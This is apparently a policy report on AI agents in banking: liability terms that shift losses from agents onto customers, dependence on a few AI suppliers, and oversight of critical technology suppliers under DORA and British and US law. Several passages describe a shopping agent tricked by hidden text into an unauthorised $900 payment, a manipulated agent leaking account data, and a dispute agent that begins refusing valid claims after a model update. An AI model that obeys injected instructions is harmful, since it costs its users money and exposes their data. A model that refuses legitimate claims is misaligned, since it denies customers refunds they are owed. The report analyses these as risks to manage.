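Most banks already allowed read-only access or were moving towards it, according to Madison Mills. Read-only access lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money, as with the budgeting apps that banks have allowed for years. This prevents direct theft, but a manipulated agent could still leak what it reads.

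### Terms that put the loss on customers

Banks also rewrote their contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The bank may also block such tools. Customers accept the new terms by continuing to use its online services.

Under Wells Fargo's new clause, an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", according to Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. He says the clause covers about 70 million digital customers. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have made similar changes.

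Wells Fargo extended its rule on sharing account access with other people to cover software. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer who lets a relative or employee use her account has authorised all of that person's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", and is solely responsible for them unless the law prohibits it.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits such terms. Customers cannot waive their rights under it, so a bank cannot use a contract to make an unauthorised transfer authorised. Wells Fargo's clause mostly matches what Regulation E probably already provides when an agent exceeds its instructions. Citi's clause is more doubtful, because a thief who steals a password from a hacked agent is very different from someone to whom the customer lent a card.

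The act covers only personal accounts, so businesses have fewer legal protections against their banks than consumers do. If a small company's agent pays a false invoice, the company's contract may decide who bears the loss.

Even an unenforceable term can cost a customer money, because if she has read that she uses agents at her own risk, she may not report a theft that the bank would have to refund. She would also find it hard to challenge the term in court, because Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions.

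Regulators are therefore better placed than most customers to test these terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that in early December they were examining banks' policies on liability for agents more closely. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether large banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Neither inquiry had produced a public finding. California also has limited power over the largest banks because they are national banks. A state's attorney general can sue a national bank, but state examiners cannot inspect it as the OCC does.

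### Who should bear the loss

Banks argue that they did not choose the customer's agent, cannot test it, and often cannot identify it. If they had to refund every mistake, they would in effect be insuring other companies' software for free, and customers would have less reason to choose a careful agent. This argument is strongest in the case of the hiking boots, since no bank could know which shoes the customer wanted.

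The case for leaving the loss with the customer is weaker for the $900 payment. She cannot inspect the agent either, and she never saw the hidden text that tricked it. The bank sees millions of payments and can delay one that is unusually large or goes to a new account. If the bank's terms leave the whole loss with her, it has less reason to build those checks.

Technology firms can argue that banks' restrictions on outside agents limit competition. *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report (Colliander, 2026), points out that banks are tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants. A bank that shuts out rival agents for safety therefore also protects its own product. The FCA's reviewers also worried that a bank could adopt an open standard for connecting agents but make as little as possible available through it. Technology firms can also cite US law, which gives consumers a right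 to their own financial data and defines "consumer" to include an agent acting on a consumer's behalf. However, Congress presumably had human agents in mind when it passed the law in 2010, and the right covers data, not payments.

These firms are in a weaker position on liability. The developer of a shopping agent profits from it and can do more than anyone else to make it resist hidden instructions. A developer that wants access to customers' accounts should probably accept some of the losses from successful attacks.

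Banks could avoid much of the dispute by giving agents a separate login with its own limits. Wells Fargo already lets customers restrict some human helpers to viewing an account. A similar login for the shopping agent could allow purchases of up to $120 and no transfers to strangers, so the bank would stop the $900 payment whatever the agent had read. The customer would then bear the losses from poor choices within her limits, the bank those from any payment it let through above them, and the developer those from thefts from its own systems.

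The Mills Review recommended something similar. It asked the FCA to work on a "trusted agent protocol", under which a customer could give an agent limited permission and withdraw it at any time, and a bank could check that permission before paying. Payment companies are building parts of this system, including digital tokens that identify the agent and spending controls. But the review found that the competing systems do not work with one another, and Britain has no register of companies that operate agents. It warned that, without a common framework, each card network or platform would set its own rules on who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

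## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

A bank is responsible for what its AI agent does, but other companies make most of the technology. The bank therefore carries third-party risk, the risk of relying on outside suppliers. If many of its services, or many banks, depend on the same few companies, there is also concentration risk.

### From the chip to the bank

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a case study of the generative AI supply chain, which has five layers. How much a bank can see of each layer depends largely on whether it has a contract with a supplier in that layer.

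| Layer | Examples of suppliers | What a bank can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, TSMC | Little, unless it buys its own | Whether its suppliers could get through a shortage |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba | Reliability and data locations, if it has its own contract | Which cloud services its other suppliers depend on |
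| Training data | Public sources, data companies, the developers themselves | A general description | The data |
| Foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek | The model's answers and the developer's summary of its tests | How the developer trained it, and the full tests |
| Application | Software vendors | Features, contract terms and release notes | Sometimes, which model the product uses |

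The FSB considered chips the most concentrated layer. Some financial firms buy chips directly, but many more depend on them through a cloud company. Cloud computing is also highly concentrated, partly because customers find it expensive to leave a provider.

A single technology company may design chips, rent out computing power, train a model and sell office software that contains it. This can give a bank a fast and fairly cheap product, but the FSB warned that such companies may set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using other firms' technology. A bank that buys everything from one such company depends on a single supplier, even if it signs several contracts.

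Most large language models in finance come from a small number of developers that do not share their training data, testing methods or validation data, according to GFMA, the trade body for large financial firms. A validator would normally check whether a model's data resemble the bank's customers, but cannot do so without access to the data. In one example in the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft on sound practices, even the model's vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model arrives at its outputs.

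Vendors can also add AI features to software a bank already uses, without anyone at the bank deciding to buy AI. Some international banks now read vendors' release notes to catch these additions.

### What supervisors expect of the bank

The Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) replaced a 2005 paper on outsourcing as the guidance for banks. Besides outsourcing, banks now depend on suppliers for services they never performed themselves, such as running a language model. Nine of the twelve principles are for banks and three are for supervisors. The principles apply to any technology and mainly concern large banks that operate internationally.

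The principles are guidance and do not bind banks by themselves. Supervisors in the United States and Britain also set most of their expectations about suppliers through guidance. The European Union has a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to include audit and exit terms in contracts for technology that supports critical functions.

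Under the Basel principles, a bank first decides how critical a service is. A service is critical if its failure could significantly impair the bank's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The dispute agent would probably qualify, because the bank must still meet Regulation E's deadlines if the agent stops working, but the assistant that drafts internal memos would not.

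The bank then carries out due diligence, investigating the supplier before signing. It looks at the supplier's finances, security, staff and control over its own suppliers, and considers how hard it would be to leave. A certificate showing that the developer meets an industry standard is useful evidence, but the Basel Committee warns that it may not give a bank enough assurance for a critical service.

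For most services, the contract should "consider" a long list of terms. For critical services, it should include them, along with several stricter ones. At the bank with the dispute agent, these would mean that:

- the bank can audit the developer and its key suppliers, and so can supervisors where the law allows
- the developer reports incidents and material changes to its service
- it gives notice before it uses or changes a key supplier
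- it commits to a maximum downtime or a minimum level of availability
- it says where it processes customers' data
- the bank can end the contract and get its data back in a usable format.

Advance notice of model changes is especially important for agents, but each company in the supply chain uses up part of the notice period. If a developer gives a software vendor 30 days' warning of a new model and the vendor spends three weeks testing its own product, the bank has nine days left. If the contract requires notice only of "material" changes, the developer may consider an update minor because the model's average performance hardly changes, even though the agent begins to refuse a particular kind of claim. A bank would be better protected by the right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

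After signing a contract, the bank should keep a register of its suppliers and their key suppliers, monitor them, and plan for the end of the contract. Its board remains responsible for overseeing these risks, even if the contract splits security and maintenance between the bank and the supplier.

### When the developer withholds information

The FSB's twelfth sound practice applies these ideas to AI. According to DIGIT, the final version covers performance, transparency, data quality, supply chain concentration and business continuity.

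The June draft recommends model cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's data, uses, likely errors and limitations. The FSB noted that these cards generally aren't written for finance and may not explain how to connect a model or agent safely to a bank's systems. It suggested that banks, authorities and developers write versions for the financial sector. A British industry group has already produced a framework for dividing responsibilities between banks and AI suppliers.

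If a bank still can't get enough information, it should use compensating controls, such as extra testing, stricter human approval, and starting with low-risk uses. The bank can also ask for warranties (promises about the product) and indemnities (promises to cover certain losses). The FSB calls compensating controls "sub-optimal" and says a bank may decide not to use a product if the controls do not reduce the risk enough.

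In the FSB's example of a poorly understood model, an insurer lets only some of its claims staff use the model, has qualified people check its output, and sends none of that output directly to customers. The insurer will extend the system only after more tests.

The bank can make up for much of what it doesn't know about the training data by testing the dispute agent on its own past cases, including plenty with foreign merchants' names. The bank may even learn more this way than it would from the training data, because the tests show how the agent treats the bank's own customers. But they can't show whether the developer has spare computers or whether a thief could get into its systems. For that, the bank needs information from the developer or from an auditor it trusts.

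### Bargaining with a large developer

GFMA doubts that banks can get what these texts recommend. In its July response to the draft, it said financial firms may lack bargaining power with AI suppliers, so expecting them to reduce risk through contracts may be unrealistic. Dependence on a few suppliers weakens their position further. GFMA's members include some of the world's largest financial firms, and small banks would presumably find negotiating even harder.

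GFMA has an interest in lower regulatory expectations, which would save its members work. Its letter names no developer and gives no example of a contract term that a developer refused. By contrast, the FSB's case study describes international banks that have updated their contracts to cover AI issues such as data retention, cybersecurity and notice of changes. It does not identify the suppliers that agreed, so the banks may have had more success with small software vendors than with the largest developers.

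Some terms are also easier for a developer to grant than others. It can send every customer the same notice of a new model, but it can't let every customer inspect its offices. If fifty banks each sent auditors for two weeks a year, the developer would have to host 100 weeks of audits annually. The Basel principles allow pooled audits, in which several banks share one team, so a single two-week visit might serve all fifty.

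A binding law can also help a bank negotiate. A bank in the EU can tell a developer that the law requires audit rights in any contract for a critical function. A US bank that can cite only guidance has a weaker argument, since the developer may reply that the term is optional.

A large bank can probably get an AI supplier to agree to give notice of changes, report incidents and let the bank control where its data go. It is much less likely to obtain the training data or unlimited compensation. A small bank will mostly have to accept the standard contract, so its main choice is whether to use the product for something important. Standard disclosures, which the Global Financial Markets Association supports, would help small banks most because the developer would write them for all its customers.

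### Replacing the model behind an agent

A bank can credibly threaten to leave a supplier only if it can replace the supplier's model. The Basel Committee suggests several ways to manage dependence on one supplier, including having backup suppliers and keeping the ability to bring the service in-house. The FSB's draft adds the option of doing the work by hand. GFMA asked for realism about exit plans because firms may find it hard to replace AI systems.

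Connecting the dispute agent to a different model might take a few days, but showing that the new agent is as good as the old one is harder. Staff have adjusted the instructions to suit the current model, and another model may interpret them differently. Staff would have to check again that the agent uses each tool correctly, stops when a case needs approval, and resists hidden instructions in customers' documents.

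Switching developers may also mean replacing controls around the model. According to GFMA, major developers often supply their own guardrails, audit logs and control interfaces, which do not work with other developers' models. A bank that relies on these tools has to rebuild part of its monitoring, but it can keep any limits it built in its own software, such as the $500 cap on refunds.

Suppose the bank knows that the old agent gets 1% of cases wrong, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the new one gets 1.5% wrong. Using the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, it needs to run the new agent on about 3,500 past cases and compare the results with the right answers. If staff take twelve minutes to establish each right answer, the work takes 700 hours, or about a month for four people. Checking fifty such agents this way would take 20 people a year.

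A bank can prepare to change supplier with little extra work. If its clerks already decide 100 cases a day without seeing the agent's answer, as a check on human oversight, they will produce 3,500 suitable test cases in five weeks. The bank can use those cases to test any number of models. Because developers regularly retire old models, a bank has to keep repeating most of this testing even if it never changes supplier.

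A well-prepared bank can realistically replace an AI model over a few months. If the developer fails and the bank has to replace the model within a day, it needs a second model that it has already tested and kept connected. Even then, the second developer may not have enough computing power, because other banks will be turning to it at the same time. Exit plans that would work for one bank alone may fail when many banks use them at once.

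Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that in August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged financial firms and technology companies to prepare for severe disruption across many firms or through "shared technology dependencies". An exit plan that assumes only one bank needs to leave a supplier would not prepare a bank for such disruption.

Banks can also reduce their dependence on suppliers by using open-weight models. The developers of these models publish the learned numbers that make them up, so a bank can keep a copy on its own computers that nobody else can withdraw or change. The FSB noted that in July 2025, six of the top 25 language models on a popular public ranking had open-source licences, although proprietary models were generally stronger and more widely used. The bank would still need chips and people to run the model. It would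 often have no contract with the developer, so it would have little recourse if it found a serious flaw. Several of the best-known open-weight models are Chinese, and US examiners were asking banks about this in October.

Having more suppliers is not always safer. The FSB pointed out that a bank's systems may be harder to manage if it has too many. For most banks, one tested alternative for each critical agent is probably more useful than a long list of approved suppliers.

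### How concentrated the market is

The FSB's October 2025 report takes its main market figures from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. The FSB considers these surveys among the richest public sources on the subject.

| British financial firms | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI uses that outside suppliers implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model suppliers' share of all those that firms named | 18% | 44% |
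| Top three cloud suppliers' share | Not given | About 75% |

Firms' choice of models therefore became much more concentrated in two years. But the 44% is a share of the suppliers that firms named, not of their spending or the number of cases they handled. A bank with one rarely used chatbot can count as much as a bank that runs its disputes department on the same model. The figures also describe 2024, before agents were common in finance.

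Firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that suppliers implemented as highly material, and 12% of those based on foundation models, so most of the dependence was on tools that a bank could manage without for a while. Firms still ranked dependence on critical suppliers as the second most important AI risk to the financial system, behind cybersecurity. Swiss figures from 2024 show that more than 90% of the firms that used AI had chatbots from AI companies, which suggests that basic use of outside AI had become almost universal among them.

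Authorities know less about how serious this dependence is. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and an international organisation. Many tracked the use of outside AI suppliers, but only a few tried to establish which AI services were critical. The FSB found little evidence that authorities had examined in depth whether banks could replace these services. Most authorities relied on surveys of financial firms, and these surveys generally did not include the AI companies.

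To help fill the gaps, the FSB proposed indicators that authorities could collect:

| Question | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| How much do firms rely on suppliers? | Share of AI applications that suppliers implement; share that use pre-trained models |
| Are the services critical? | Number of critical AI services in firms' registers and recovery plans |
| Is supply concentrated? | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones; market shares at each layer |
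| Could firms switch? | Cost of switching and time needed; number of competitive suppliers |
| Would a failure affect the system? | Share of the financial sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations depend on outside AI |

Switching time will be the hardest to measure, because a bank that has never replaced a model can only guess. A supervisor would get better information by asking a few large banks to each move one agent to a different model and report how long it took. The banks could use a copy of the agent that can't make payments, so no customer would be at risk.

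The indicators also don't specify what authorities should count, and that choice can greatly change the measured level of concentration. GFMA asked the FSB to clarify whether concentration risk refers to suppliers, models, infrastructure such as the cloud, or some combination.

### Five banks and three vendors

Suppose five banks of equal size buy dispute agents from software vendors. Two banks use Vendor A, two use Vendor B and one uses Vendor C. Vendors A and B both build on the same foundation model, while C uses another. If the shared model fails, four of the five banks lose their agents at once. A supervisor who looks only at the banks' contracts might miss this risk, because no vendor serves more than two banks.

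Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. It reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so the index rises sharply when two of them turn out to depend on the same company. The last row of the table assumes that both models run in the same cloud.

| What the supervisor counts | Shares | Calculation | Index |
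|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1,600 + 1,600 + 400 | 3,600 |
| Models | 80%, 20% | 6,400 + 400 | 6,800 |
| Clouds | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

US competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, but that threshold is of little use for a group of five banks, because the index would be 2,000 even if each had its own supplier. The increase from 3,600 to 6,800 is more informative, because it shows how much concentration is hidden when suppliers are counted by vendor name. A top-three share does not show this, and the British figure of 44% is compatible with an index from about 650 to 1,900.

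The banks' sizes also matter. If Vendor C's only customer handles 60% of all disputes and the other four banks handle 10% each, the index weighted by disputes is 4,400 for vendors and 5,200 for models. More disputes would then depend on C's model, which only one bank uses, than on the model A and B share. Supervisors therefore need to know how much work each agent does as well as which model it uses.

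Hidden concentration can also undermine a single bank's backup plan. A bank that uses Vendor A might pay Vendor B to stand by in case A fails. This would protect the bank if A went bankrupt, but not if the model both vendors use broke down. The Basel Committee counts several suppliers' dependence on the same key company as a concentration risk for the bank, and expects banks to include key companies further down the supply chain in their registers.

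A register that lists companies but not models can still fail to show that banks depend on the same model. Vendor A might buy a model directly from its developer while Vendor B gets the same model through a cloud service, so their customers' registers could name different suppliers. To find the overlap, a supervisor would need each bank to record the model, its version and where it runs, and would then have to combine the registers.

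GFMA argued that authorities should treat dependence on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the whole system and not leave individual firms to manage it. This is largely right for the five banks, since none can see the others' registers. Some countries can also designate important suppliers for direct oversight, which no bank can do. But the bank that hired Vendor B as a backup could have discovered its mistake by asking both vendors which model they used.

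## Direct oversight of critical technology suppliers

Authorities in the EU and Britain now oversee some technology suppliers directly, and US agencies have long had the power to examine companies that do work for banks. The EU's list of November 2025 and Britain's nine designations up to November 2026 both include Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers, but neither includes a company whose main business is developing AI models.

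### Why supervising the banks was not enough

No single bank can manage the risk of the whole sector depending on the same developer. A bank can arrange its own backup, but it cannot make the developer keep spare computers or improve security for every bank.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring this problem in 2017. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. European Union lawmakers worried that a cyber incident at a shared supplier could spread through the financial system much faster than other kinds of risk.

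EU lawmakers decided against strict caps on how much business banks may give to one supplier, because they thought such caps might hinder business and restrict firms' freedom to choose their contracts. Banks may therefore keep depending on the same few companies, and the authorities instead check whether those companies are reliable.

### How DORA works

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), oversight of suppliers begins with registers kept by banks. Each bank must list all its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services and mark those that support critical or important functions. It must report to its supervisor each year on its new contracts and provide the full register on request.

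Three EU agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, use this information to decide which suppliers are critical. One covers banking, one insurance and pensions, and one securities markets. They consider four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and their assets
- how important those firms are, including how many are systemically important banks
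- how far firms' critical or important functions depend on the supplier, directly or through other suppliers
- how hard the supplier would be to replace.

Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2* shows that more detailed rules limit the first criterion to services that support critical or important functions. Even a supplier used by every bank in Europe could therefore score low if the banks used it only to draft memos.

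A supplier has six weeks to respond to the authorities' assessment. If the authorities designate a company from outside the EU as critical, it must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms will no longer be allowed to use its services.

Each designated supplier's lead overseer is whichever of the three agencies is responsible for most of the assets held by the supplier's financial customers. For a company that mainly serves banks, this would normally be the European Banking Authority. The overseer writes a yearly plan and works with a team that includes national supervisors. It examines the supplier's security, reliability, data centres, testing and incident reporting, and whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. The supplier pays for this oversight through fees proportionate to its turnover.

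The overseer can demand documents, summon the supplier's representatives, enter its premises and seal its records. Outside the EU, it can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object. Otherwise, it has to rely on the documents it has. This is a serious limit for AI, because several of the leading developers are American and an EU subsidiary may be little more than a sales office.

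A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months, which is roughly 0.5% of its annual turnover. A large developer might accept that penalty rather than reveal how it trains its models.

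After an inspection, the overseer has three months to issue recommendations, for example on how the supplier installs security updates or uses subcontractors. The supplier then has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. The overseer can publicly name a supplier that does not reply or gives an inadequate explanation, but it cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation.

The strongest power is over the banks that use these suppliers. National supervisors tell banks about the risks that led to the recommendations, and banks must take those risks into account. If a bank does too little about them, its supervisor can, as a last resort, order it to suspend the supplier's service or end the contract.

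If supervisors ordered a bank to suspend the model behind its card-dispute agent, the bank would have to handle 20,000 cases a day by hand. Ordering many banks to do so at once could cause the kind of disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. DORA therefore requires supervisors to consider the effect on continuity and give banks time to adjust. The power to order a suspension is most credible against suppliers that banks can easily replace, but those suppliers are the least likely to be designated as critical.

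### The EU's first list

The three agencies published their first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025, using data from firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the list as including the large cloud companies, data centre operators, network companies and providers of specialised financial technology. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among the suppliers. The list also includes Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The agencies must update it every year, so the second version was due around the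 end of 2026.

DORA oversight partly covers some AI developers through their links to cloud groups. Google develops its own models, and DORA requires the agencies to assess the services of a supplier's whole group together. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, although banks can buy their models through the large cloud providers. An overseer can ask a cloud provider about its subcontractors and recommend changes to those arrangements, but the provider's designation does not let the overseer inspect a separate developer's offices or find out how that developer tests a new model.

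### Britain's critical third parties

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually after the financial regulators recommend them. A supplier meets the legal test if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, by the law firm Linklaters, explains that the supplier has three months to make its case and the Treasury has up to three more to decide.

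The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock supplies financial firms with investment software, and Form3 runs payment technology. The government expects the total number of designations to stay small.

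The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these suppliers. A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, especially during a major incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). It must also follow six fundamental rules, which the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. More detailed rules apply to the services the Treasury identifies as material.

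These rules bind the supplier itself, unlike a DORA recommendation, but they cover only the resilience of services to the financial sector. Britain also designates particular companies, such as Google Cloud EMEA Limited, so regulators can examine Google's models only to the extent that this company sells them as part of a critical service.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the government must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence. When it designated the cloud companies in July, the committee welcomed the decision but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as AI use grew, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first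 technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). By late November the Treasury had not acted on the committee's recommendation to designate the major AI providers.

### What US examiners can reach

The United States has no equivalent list. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine and regulate certain services that a bank outsources, as though the bank were performing them on its own premises. These include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and similar functions. Congress had cheque processing in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover much modern software.

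The agencies already examine significant service providers, according to the law firm Covington's *OCC RFI on community bank engagement with core and essential service providers* (2025). They first formally examined a cloud company in 2019, when they visited Amazon Web Services, and the Federal Reserve later hired more staff for such work, according to WatersTechnology's *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*.

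Findings from supplier examinations are confidential, as they are for banks. In November 2025 the OCC asked for views on sharing parts of them with more of the banks it supervises. Banks and financial technology companies responded by asking for closer supervision of the companies that run banks' core systems, such as Fiserv. They complained that it was hard to leave these companies or connect other suppliers' products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026). A bank that finds an AI model hard to replace could want the model's developer examined for the same reason.

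So far, US agencies seem to be approaching AI developers through their customers. In May 2026, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said regulators were considering supervisory approaches to Anthropic's frontier model Mythos (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic’s Mythos AI, Bowman says*). Those approaches would apply to banks. No agency appears to have announced an examination of a model developer itself.

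US law also lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate large non-bank financial companies for Federal Reserve supervision. In March 2026 the council proposed making such designations much harder. The proposal matters little for AI developers, because the law covers only companies whose business is mainly financial.

### Applying the tests to a model developer

Suppose an independent developer's model runs the card-dispute agents at eight of a country's ten largest banks. Three of the eight buy the model directly, and five get it through software vendors.

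| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury | The federal banking agencies |
| Test | Customers' number, size and importance; reliance in critical functions; difficulty of replacement | Failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | The company performs a covered service for a bank |
| Main power over the supplier | Inspections, non-binding recommendations, and penalties for obstruction | Binding rules on resilience | Examination of its work for banks |
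| Would the developer qualify? | Probably | Probably not yet | Probably, at least for direct contracts |

The developer's measured reach under DORA depends on how well the authorities can trace its indirect customers. It serves 80% of the large banks, but only 30% through direct contracts, and the law counts both direct and indirect reliance. Dispute handling would also have to qualify as a critical or important function, which it probably would because of the legal deadlines.

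The hardest criterion to judge is whether banks could replace the developer. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 69% of respondents relied on OpenAI, just over half used Google's models and a little more than a third used Anthropic's, according to Global News. These shares add up to more than 150%, so many respondents must use at least two developers. This overlap makes OpenAI look easier to replace than the 69% suggests, although a bank that uses a second developer's chatbot may not have tested that developer's model in a dispute agent.

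Britain's test is harder to meet. If dispute agents stopped at eight large banks for three days, many customers would be angry and the banks would have a large backlog, but people could still use their cards and withdraw their savings. It would be hard to argue that this threatened financial stability. If the same model also released payments or managed the banks' cash, the developer would very probably qualify. The developer might also qualify sooner on the confidence part of the test, for example if customers began to doubt that banks would refund fraud.

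US agencies don't have to show that a supplier threatens the financial system before examining it. A developer whose model decides disputes and posts refunds is arguably doing a bank's bookkeeping, so the agencies could examine it even if it served only one small bank. Their authority is less certain when the bank's contract is with a vendor and the developer only supplies that vendor. A developer could also argue that it rents out a general tool and that the bank performs the service itself, since the bank wrote the instructions and connected the agent to its accounts.

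None of the three regimes works well for open-weight models. All eight banks could share a flaw in the same downloaded model, but its developer would not be providing them with a service.

### The case for designating developers

The strongest reason to designate a developer is that it can then answer the same questions once for the whole sector. The Consumer Bankers Association wants banks and regulators to understand what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model, has an outage, suffers a cyber incident or becomes difficult to replace. Banks that ask separately may each get the same marketing document, whereas a regulator with legal powers can insist on seeing the capacity plans and security tests, and can compare them with what other developers do.

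Designation would also help banks that buy models through vendors and have no contract with the developer. It would give regulators a contact at the developer before an emergency, so that during an outage they would already know who can tell them when the service will return.

Banks' reliance on outside AI for important work also seems to be growing. The latest Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A designation would depend on how many of those systems rely on the same developer, which the figure does not show.

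### The case against

Designated suppliers' public comments have been polite. In the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, Amazon Web Services backed the regime's aims, while Google Cloud made its confidence conditional on "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". Bloomberg, which is on both the British and EU lists, said a coherent global approach would be key. Without one, a supplier under several regimes may have to prepare similar evidence in different formats and report one incident to several authorities. British and EU authorities have signed a memorandum on sharing information, which should reduce some of this duplication.

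Suppliers may also object that financial rules will affect customers outside finance. If a regulator asked a developer to delay an update until banks had tested it, hospitals and software companies might have to wait too. DORA gives a supplier 30 days to provide evidence of such effects before the overseer issues its recommendations. The developer could avoid most of the problem by keeping the old version available to banks, but would have to pay for the extra computing power.

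The EU charges suppliers for overseeing them, and British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers could pass these charges on to banks. The fees would be a small expense for the largest developers but could matter to a smaller one with several big banks as customers.

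Another worry is that banks will treat designation as an official endorsement. A purchasing manager choosing between two developers might prefer the one that the Bank of England oversees, which would make the sector even more dependent on that developer. The FCA says that designation "is not the same as authorisation" and that banks remain responsible for their suppliers. That is legally clear, but managers may still prefer a designated supplier because the choice would be easier to defend if something went wrong. DORA lets suppliers apply for designation, and a company would be unlikely to accept the inspections and fees unless it expected some commercial benefit.

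Designation could also lead banks to assume that overseers check more than they do. The EU and British regimes were built for suppliers such as cloud companies, which endanger banks mainly by going down or letting an attacker in. A model can run without interruption and still refuse valid claims after an update. An overseer could examine how the developer tests its updates, but DORA does not require it to judge whether the model's decisions are right for a particular bank, which only the bank can test properly.

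Designation also could not protect a bank from a foreign government's decisions. In 2026 the United States temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's most powerful models for users outside the country, and foreign banks began to look for other providers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, a Risk.net report. A European or British overseer could have fined or instructed the developer, but that would not have restored the service, so a tested alternative would have helped those banks more than any inspection.

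The case for designating a developer depends on what banks let its model do. As long as agents mostly help staff and few can make payments, regulators would probably gain more from registers that name the model behind each product than from designating developers. But a British designation takes about six months, and banks can connect an existing model to their payment systems much faster. The Treasury should therefore start gathering evidence on a developer when large banks begin testing its model for payments, before they depend on it.

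## Keeping critical services running when AI fails

Even if regulators oversee an AI developer closely, its service may go down, and banks will then have to serve their customers without it. Operational resilience is a bank's ability to keep its critical services running through a disruption. Supervisors had developed a procedure for building this resilience before banks used AI agents.

### From a list of services to a tested plan

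The Basel Committee (2021) issued its principles on operational resilience in March 2021, a year into a pandemic that had disrupted banks' staff, offices and suppliers all at once. The principles are non-binding guidelines, and the Committee's programme for checking whether countries have adopted its standards does not cover them. Britain put a similar approach into binding rules, which took effect in March 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority explains in a supervisory statement how it expects banks to meet those rules.

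A bank begins by identifying the services it must protect. Under the PRA's rules, a service is important if disrupting it could threaten the bank's soundness or, at the largest banks, the stability of the UK financial system. Refunding disputed card payments would more likely qualify under the FCA's parallel rule, which covers services whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm. The dispute agent itself would not count as an important service, because it is only a means of delivering refunds, which the bank must protect whether an agent or a clerk decides them.

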